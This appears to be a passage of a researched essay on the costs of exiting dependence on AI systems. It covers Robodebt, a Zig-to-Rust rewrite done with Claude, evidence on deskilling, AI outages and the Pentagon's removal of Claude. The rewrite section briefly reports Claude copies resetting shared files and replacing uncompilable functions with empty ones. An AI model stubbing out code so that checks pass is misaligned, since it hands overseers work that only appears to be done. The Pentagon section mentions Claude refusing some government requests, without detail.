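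The system compared the income people declared to the Department of Human Services with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, it averaged the employer's figure over the period and calculated a debt from the result. A man who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, would be treated as earning $1,000 a fortnight all year. He would appear to have had an income while he was unemployed and could receive a demand for repayment.

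Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files with discrepancies each year, according to the Royal Commission report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It was part of a May 2015 budget package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Those savings depended on keeping people away from staff, and the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off its letters.

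There is good evidence that the savings made the scheme harder to stop. By 2016 the department had ample reason for doubt. Its own 2014 analysis had shown that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Yet the commission concluded that "it was never an option to stop" because of the focus on savings and on fulfilling what the budget measures had promised. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reports that decision-makers in the department judged success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved.

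The government then relied more heavily on the scheme. In December 2016 it approved new measures, and according to the Attorney-General's Department, their savings contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget. The commission accepted that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, believed Cabinet's decision obliged him to carry on. But it thought he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a senior colleague. In terms of the five steps, the national budget was a second routine built on the system's output, and the government came to depend on that output before the system had produced much of it.

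Booked savings explain the later years less well. The department paused the online system in January 2017 after heavy public criticism, and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that it complied with the law. The department could therefore stop the system when it wanted to. According to the commission's overview, it also became apparent that the scheme would never reach the promised savings, partly because the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The scheme still continued until late 2019, although a government interested only in the money would have had good reason to stop it earlier.

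Officials also acted to protect themselves. The commission found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman and that senior staff had avoided seeking independent legal advice because it would probably have confirmed that averaging was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was legal. The government changed its position only after two court cases and an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser.

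The booked savings probably helped keep Robodebt running, most clearly in 2016, but from 2017 concealment and the wish to avoid embarrassment seem to have been at least as important. The commission inferred motives from documents and testimony, and there was no otherwise similar scheme without booked savings to compare it with.

The scheme saved far less than planned and cost more than it saved. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* put the savings at $406 million and the cost at $971 million. The government had intended to save $4.7 billion after extending the scheme. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the report came out, quoted the report's figure for the net cost, about $565 million. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. The commission was aware that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide.

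Robodebt points to an obstacle that the exit formula doesn't include. The department still had people who could review files by hand, so rebuilding and rehiring can't have been the main difficulty. Stopping would have left a shortfall in a published budget, which ministers would have had to explain. The purchasing manager could face a smaller version of this problem if the finance director has already spent the buyer's salary on something else. Giving up the agent would then look like overspending, even if it saved money within two years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such savings and show them to the finance department, which could then test the savings before anyone relied on them.

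### Does AI make it cheaper to leave?

The technology that creates the dependence may also make it much cheaper to escape. If a language model can write software quickly, it can help build the replacement, and an exit cost of $1.5 million might soon be out of date. The best evidence comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

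Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because Zig leaves programmers to manage memory largely by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory as a result. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes. But he estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features. His realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing the faults one by one. Bun was locked in as Farrell and Klemperer use the term, though to a language rather than a company.

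Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For the full translation, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults in it. The first complete version did not work at all, and fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies disrupted the others' work by resetting shared files, and at one point Claude was replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. Sumner fixed such problems by changing the instructions, and continued until every existing test passed on all six platforms.

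At list prices, the computing cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per original line. Sumner knew of 19 new faults, all since fixed, and counted 128 old bugs that the new version had removed. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He also used a version of Claude that customers couldn't yet buy. The year of work is his own estimate, although The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a conventional rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found it running the Rust version, which is outside confirmation that the code works in practice.

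The project is strong evidence that AI can cut the cost of rebuilding, even allowing for Sumner's interest. A company leaving a persistent agent could have a model write new connections to its planning software in days. It could also have a rival agent read three years of email and draft a new purchasing handbook, which would take a person months.

But Sumner had a reliable way to tell when the replacement was right. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million checks. They were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old code and the new. The purchasing company has no such tests for its supplier ratings. If the rival agent gives supplier B a lower score than the old one did, that could be an improvement, or the rival might have no record of the port strike because the company deleted the manager's message. The company would need the old agent's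 notes to find out, and faster programming won't recover them if the AI supplier doesn't let customers export them.

AI reduces the cost of rehiring and retraining much less. With AI, Sumner was the only engineer on a job that would otherwise have needed three, but he had written the first version of Bun, spent most of the 11 days watching the work and read much of the old and new code side by side. A company that has let its buyers go would first have to find someone who knows its purchasing as well as Sumner knew Bun.

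A changeover loses less output when writing the software is the slow part, as when Sumner avoided a year without improvements to Bun. But the company reviews its suppliers every quarter, so it may need two or three quarters to see whether a new agent handles the reviews well. The agent's mistakes in that time may also be harder to repair than a fault in a program. For example, the new agent might overlook an extension that the old one had confirmed to supplier D. If the company then cancels the order, an apology may not bring the supplier back.

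In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of rebuilding by 90% and halves the lost output, but leaves rehiring and retraining unchanged. The exit cost after three years falls from $1.5 million to $760,000, and the largest yearly price rise the company would tolerate falls from $500,000 to about $253,000. Two-thirds of the remaining exit cost is for rehiring and retraining, much of which the company could have avoided by keeping one buyer who still did some of the reviews.

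Sumner's move away from Zig also depended on an Anthropic model, which posed little risk because his team belongs to Anthropic. A company that plans to replace an agent using a model from the same supplier is in a weaker position, because it could lose the agent and the means of replacing it at the same time.

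## What happens to the people who used to do the work?

In the purchasing example, rehiring and retraining became the largest part of the exit cost once AI had made the software cheap to rebuild. Their cost depends on what the remaining staff can still do and whether anyone new is learning the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why automation tends to damage both the skills of existing staff and the training of new staff.

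### Watching and taking over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that engineers automate whatever they know how to specify and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent several years only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and she starts with little idea of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do in an emergency.

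Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

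The purchasing manager is in a similar position. When she compiled the scorecards herself, she learned what a normal quarter looked like by entering the delivery times every quarter. Now she mainly sees the odd cases the agent sends her, such as supplier B's late deliveries, and has to judge them without that background.

The first operators to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to learn. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

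Her paper is an argument supported by some studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. It also covers several losses that can happen separately. A person can lose a skill, an organisation can lose knowledge that many people shared, and an occupation can stop taking in the beginners who would have become its experts. For example, a company whose senior buyers all keep their skills may still train nobody to replace them.

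### Endoscopists without their software

The most direct evidence on individual skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

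*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every hundred (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomized, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

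A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
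|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's last figure differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to improve with the software and keep the improvement, but found no lasting gain either. Six doctors ended with a lower rate, five with a higher one, and two stayed about the same.

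The trial has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. If those doctors ignored it, it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors still had the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using theirs. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the loss may be temporary. Among their experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of about four months after the middle one, which may be long enough to get back into practice. If so, staff would cope better with a planned exit than with a sudden outage, when they have to work unaided immediately.

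But Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection rates in unaided examinations after the software had arrived held up over three years. Doctors gain experience in three years, which could hide some loss of skill. For now, the evidence that experienced doctors get worse comes mainly from the Polish study.

### Learning to program with an assistant

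The endoscopists already knew how to do colonoscopies, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people pick up a new skill while AI helps them. In the experiment, run at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

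The programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The results varied with how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who left the coding to it scored below 40%. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86%. But Shen and Tamkin divided the 26 people with AI among six patterns of use, so each group was very small. Participants also chose their own pattern, and the keener learners may have asked more questions.

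The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show the effects of a year of such work. Records that cover longer periods provide weaker evidence of cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, though this did not hold for users on the rosters of two elite contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people developed less skill in the short term when the AI's help replaced their own reasoning.

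*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result from medicine. It compared six doctors retrospectively and found that those who had trained with detection software performed better later. The software points at a spot while the trainee is looking for one, so the trainee still does the examination. A persistent agent is more like the assistant that writes all the code, because it works while the manager is doing something else. She could ask the agent to explain every rating, but she doesn't have to.

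### What an aircraft factory forgot

The economist C. Lanier Benkard produced the standard evidence that organisations lose what they have learned. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), he studied the labour hours Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner. A factory normally needs fewer labour hours for each plane than for the last. Lockheed did at first, but its hours per plane rose again after it cut production. Benkard found that a decay in the company's experience best explained the figures, and he estimated that almost 40% of it disappeared in a year.

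Later work disputes how much of this was forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft manufacturer. The three added factors that earlier studies had left out, such as strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes. Their model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 and relied much less on forgetting to explain them. Their conclusion is less secure for the L-1011, the plane Benkard studied, because they had no figures on its parts shortages and used a substitute.

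When the assembly workers went on strike, supervisors and managers took their places on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that a company can go without its workers for a while without losing much know-how, as long as other people there still know the job.

The purchasing company may have no such people, because if the agent does all the reviews, no supervisor has spent years close enough to the work to step in. The company might not notice, because the reasons for the ratings are still in the agent's state and the reviews arrive on time. If Benkard is right, Lockheed lost its experience gradually and could see the effect in its labour hours. The purchasing company could lose most of its knowledge the day it lost the agent, unless it had kept a copy of the records and still employed someone who understood them.

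### Fewer beginners

When the purchasing company left the buyer's post empty, it also lost a job in which someone could have learned the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for a decline in such jobs across the American economy. It uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

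Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed.

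Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. If AI is the cause, firms are keeping people with tacit knowledge while closing the jobs in which others would have acquired it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, the exposed occupations were already following a somewhat different trend before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

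*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes more of the decline to remote work than to AI. A beginner takes up a senior colleague's time, and a firm accepts this partly because the beginner will one day be a senior colleague too. Remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, so hiring a beginner becomes a worse investment. This effect is difficult to separate from that of AI because the jobs people can do at home are largely those AI can help with. Ranking occupations by how well they suit remote work and by how much AI can help with them gives two lists with a correlation of 0.77.

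Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

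The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

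In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work. They add that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which remote work alone wouldn't predict. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people have jobs, up to mid-2026. It is quite possible that remote work began the decline and AI has prolonged it.

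Whether the cause is remote work or AI agents, a firm that hires no trainees in 2026 will have no one in 2036 who joined as a trainee ten years earlier. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Better supervision of remote staff would help if remote work is to blame, but not if an agent now does the tasks beginners used to learn from.

### A study of persistent agents

None of these studies follows an organisation that uses persistent agents over several years. The endoscopists' software marked spots during an examination, the programmers' assistant responded only when asked, and the aircraft factories had no AI at all. Payroll records don't show which firms run agents. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the research on learning. The large records of AI use cover millions of interactions but don't show what people learned, and the experiments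 that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

To fill the gap, researchers would have to start before companies adopt the agents, then compare those that do with similar companies that don't. Several times a year, staff would do a sample of the work unaided and check a batch of the agent's work in which the researchers had planted errors. At the purchasing company, one planted error might be a scorecard that attributes a delay to a supplier when the company caused it.

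The companies would also switch their agents off for an agreed week. Researchers could time how long the work took to resume and note which decisions staff couldn't explain from the company's files. They would record how many beginners each company hired and how long each beginner needed before handling a review alone. They would also have to track people who left, because a company can lose most of its skill through resignations even if everyone who stays does well on the tests.

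### When a lost skill matters

Many of the skills that people lose are not worth keeping. When software took over calculation, accountants moved on to better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. The purchasing manager has little reason to remember how she built her old spreadsheet. A company that kept staff in practice at everything its agent does would lose much of what the agent saves it.

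This argument fails when someone needs the skill to judge the agent's work. Shen and Tamkin list debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts as skills that people need to supervise AI, and the programmers who had AI did worse on a quiz that tested these skills. Bainbridge held that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so it may be hard to keep these skills while dropping the rest. The few programmers who let the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it are a hopeful exception, though only over a very short time.

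The argument also fails when people have to take over during a stoppage. Bainbridge accepted that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically and nobody has to run the process by hand. But an aircraft can't shut down in flight. The purchasing company could put off a supplier review for a fortnight, but it couldn't put off ordering parts for much longer than its stock lasts. If it has three weeks of stock and needs nine months to hire and train a buyer, it has good reason to keep somebody in practice, even if the agent runs for years without a fault.

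## What has happened when institutions lost or removed an AI system?

A company with three weeks of stock needs to know how suddenly it could lose its purchasing agent and how long recovery would take. Persistent agents are too new for there to be much evidence on either question. The nearest evidence comes from outages of chatbots and office software, from suppliers that cut off their customers, and from the US Defense Department, which spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude. In nearly all of these cases, people lost a model or a supplier, not an agent with its own records and a standing mandate.

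### How often AI services fail

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. In June 2026 it published a count of major disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The four together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

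Ookla counted a day if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. It calculated that median over the whole study period, the 471 days from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. This can inflate the later counts for a service that grows quickly.

Suppose a service gets 10 reports on a normal day for the first 300 days. Its user numbers then rise eightfold, and a normal day brings 80. The median over all 471 days is still 10, so any day with more than 100 reports counts as a major disruption. Reports had to rise more than tenfold to pass that mark before the growth, but only by just over a quarter afterward. The number of major disruptions counted can therefore go up even if the service fails no more often than before.

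Claude's figures show signs of this. It had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 196 days into the period. The median over 471 days is the 236th lowest daily count, so it was probably the level of a quiet day after July. In early 2026, 39 of the 90 days met the threshold, which is a lot for a measure of exceptional days.

ChatGPT was already very large when the period began. NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* gives a median of 2,157 ChatGPT reports a day in April 2025 and 1,166 a year later. A day probably needed more than 10,000 reports to count, and only two days did in the first quarter of 2026, though one of them had 55,039. Comparing Claude's 39 days with ChatGPT's two is therefore unfair to Claude.

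Growth doesn't explain all of the disruption, though. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the reliability of computing services, noted that Anthropic reported availability of about 99.05% for Claude's programming interface over the 90 days to late April. The institute called this level, equivalent to roughly 20 hours of disruption, substandard for business software. *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) reports 13 hours for Claude and 8 for ChatGPT over the 90 days to early September. Claude's availability may have improved over the summer, if its two figures cover the same services.

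Ookla could remove most of the distortion by comparing each day with the month before it, or by dividing reports by the number of users, but neither method would measure what customers lost. Thirteen hours of downtime spread over 90 days would hardly delay a quarterly supplier review, but a company that answers its customers through the same model could lose more than a full working day.

### Three suppliers in one morning

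Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Many companies plan to switch to a second AI supplier if the first fails, but that may not work when several suppliers fail on the same morning. Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models at 6.23 a.m. Pacific time, and the other two had reported problems by 7.45, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The last of the three announced a fix at 10.05.

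People first suspected a fault at a cloud or networking company that all three might share, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its network was running normally. SpaceX then disclosed that a failure at its Memphis data centre had affected Grok, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so the same failure may have affected Claude.

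OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error that began at about 7.43, or 80 minutes after Claude's first errors. Some users guessed that people who couldn't use Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but no company confirmed this.

If the Memphis explanation is right, a Claude customer with a backup contract at xAI would have had no backup that morning. OpenAI would have worked as a backup for a little over an hour. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge this kind of risk unless suppliers explain what their services depend on. The purchasing company could at least ask a second supplier which company's data centres it uses.

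### A day without Microsoft 365

The November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365, office software that includes the email program Outlook, is a better example of how institutions cope, because so many of them use the software. It began to fail on 12 November and stayed unreliable for about a day. Downdetector received reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour. Microsoft blamed a technical fault during an upgrade and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage, according to Education Week's *Microsoft Outage Shows Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider* (2026).

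Courts mostly coped by giving people more time. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines in every court in the country for 12 and 13 November and restarted them on the 16th (EconoTimes, *Brazil's Justice Council Suspends Court Deadlines After Microsoft 365 Outage*, 2026). Lawyers there receive their digital filing codes by email, so without email they couldn't file on time. In Manchester, a judge sent home the jurors in a criminal trial.

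Other organisations used older methods. British police asked people to report urgent crimes by phone, according to Republic World's *Global Microsoft 365 Outage Enters Second Day, Disrupts Outlook, Teams And Copilot*. NHS Supply Chain, which delivers supplies to English hospitals, had delays in incoming orders, but its lorries kept running. Suppliers could use a separate web portal, and its staff could phone customers.

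The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend, even after Microsoft had begun to recover, and reopened them one by one as staff checked them. Residents could still pay bills at the council's counter, and all the online services were working by Monday afternoon, according to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The piece also warns about agents that repeat unfinished orders once a connection returns.

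Extra time can't repair some losses. Maine's courts warned that they might not have received emailed requests for protection orders, which order someone to stay away from a person they have threatened. In *Microsoft outage hits courts, Congress*, Lotz (2026) quotes Gissou Nia of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that by the time a court sees an urgent request that went missing, somebody may have left the country or emptied a bank account.

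These institutions lost a channel for their work but still had the people who did the work and knew how to do it. The clerk at Hamilton's counter took payments every day. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Lotz that courts typically have manual backup plans. After three years, the purchasing company would be worse off, because the buyer has left and the handbook is out of date. A one-day outage is also weak evidence of what would happen in a month-long one.

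The failure affected AI systems indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems connecting to Microsoft 365. An agent that works through a mailbox stops being useful when the mailbox fails, even if its model is running normally.

### When the supplier decides

Suppliers normally restore a service after an outage, because they want it running as much as their customers do, but they may not bring back a service they chose to withdraw.

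Suppliers regularly retire old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many people preferred GPT-4o and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Users could move to a newer model at once, so they mainly lost their familiarity with the old one and any prompts they had adjusted to it.

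Business customers can also lose access because of a deal they had no part in. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. Cursor also offers models from other companies, so its customers could switch models and keep the tool. But a customer who had spent months writing instructions for one OpenAI model would have to retest them all.

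The supplier that withdraws service may be one the customer has never dealt with. IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* reports that in May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, which runs other firms' software. Almost everything Railway was running became unavailable. Those firms had contracts with Railway, and some may not have known that their software depended on Railway's Google account. A company that sells AI agents could rely on a cloud provider in the same way, though Railway itself is not an AI supplier.

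Some institutions leave a supplier before it cuts them off. Lotz reports that the International Criminal Court, based in the Netherlands, decided to move away from Microsoft software after the Trump administration sanctioned it. The court feared that a supplier under American law might have to stop serving it.

An agent can also stop because it reaches a limit its customer set, as Microsoft's Autopilot does at its spending cap. This is the easiest loss to reverse, since an administrator only has to raise the cap. It may also be the easiest to miss, because perhaps only the agent's owner can notice it, whereas millions of people notice within minutes when Outlook fails.

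### Why the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon case is the best-documented example of a large institution removing an AI model that its staff relied on. Anthropic was the first company to get an advanced model onto the US military's classified networks, and in July 2025 it announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. By early 2026, its model Claude was the only advanced model in use on those networks. The military mainly used Claude to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

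The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, and that a company should not be able to insert itself into the chain of command by restricting a critical tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the exceptions were narrow and didn't concern operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

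On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government had previously used such measures against foreign firms like Huawei. Anthropic sued in two courts and called the designation illegal retaliation.

Courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a designation under one law was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements and violated the First Amendment. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that Anthropic could influence what Claude does because it trains the model and could in theory send out updates, and that Claude had refused some of the government's requests.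 Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery.

Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced the decision before carrying out the review the law requires. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the court on 18 November to refuse. That week Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, defended the government's position by saying that because defence suppliers build weapons, a model they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to the supply chain.

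Government officials had recognised the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted one who conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were behind in specialised government work. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, the journalist Jason Ma (2026) described how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they risked losing access.

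### The order and the staff

A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work within the same period. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the memo, and only she could grant exemptions. She would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations, and only where no viable alternative existed. Units that applied also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

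Hegseth announced the order a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in that war. On 17 March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Many staff didn't want to stop using Claude. In a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March, a contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they had finally got people in the field comfortable with AI. Some employees were "slow-rolling" the replacement while still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

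Other staff complied, and some of their work became slower. One official said people were now using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets that Claude used to search for them. Programmers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely. Another senior official replied that they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

Palantir, a defence technology company, had more to rebuild because it had used Claude Code to create many of the prompts and workflows in its Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence and helps to select targets. Palantir would have to connect a different model and rewrite parts of the software.

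The contractors' experience varied with how they had used Claude. Lockheed Martin said it expected minimal impact because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. The companies and investors had a commercial reason to look obedient and untroubled, but a small firm that uses a model through an ordinary subscription probably can switch in days, because it doesn't need security approval for a classified network.

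### Forecasts and outcome

On 5 October, seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people had predicted how the removal would go.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal disruption | Emil Michael | Some staff lost tools or went back to slower methods. The overall loss of output is unknown |
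| Three months or longer before the military again has such a powerful tool on classified networks | Unnamed sources | Plausible. By September, Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok |
| Complete removal in 180 days, by 2 September | The March memo | About a month late |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Too long for the removal as a whole, if the department's statement is accurate |

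Michael's forecast is the hardest to judge, because he didn't define disruption. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that he was optimistic because the department had already begun to adopt other AI systems. That helps explain why the department finished much sooner than Saunders expected. Saunders was also describing the certification of a replacement system, and the department could have stopped using Claude in some places before a replacement was certified, as staff who went back to Excel had done.

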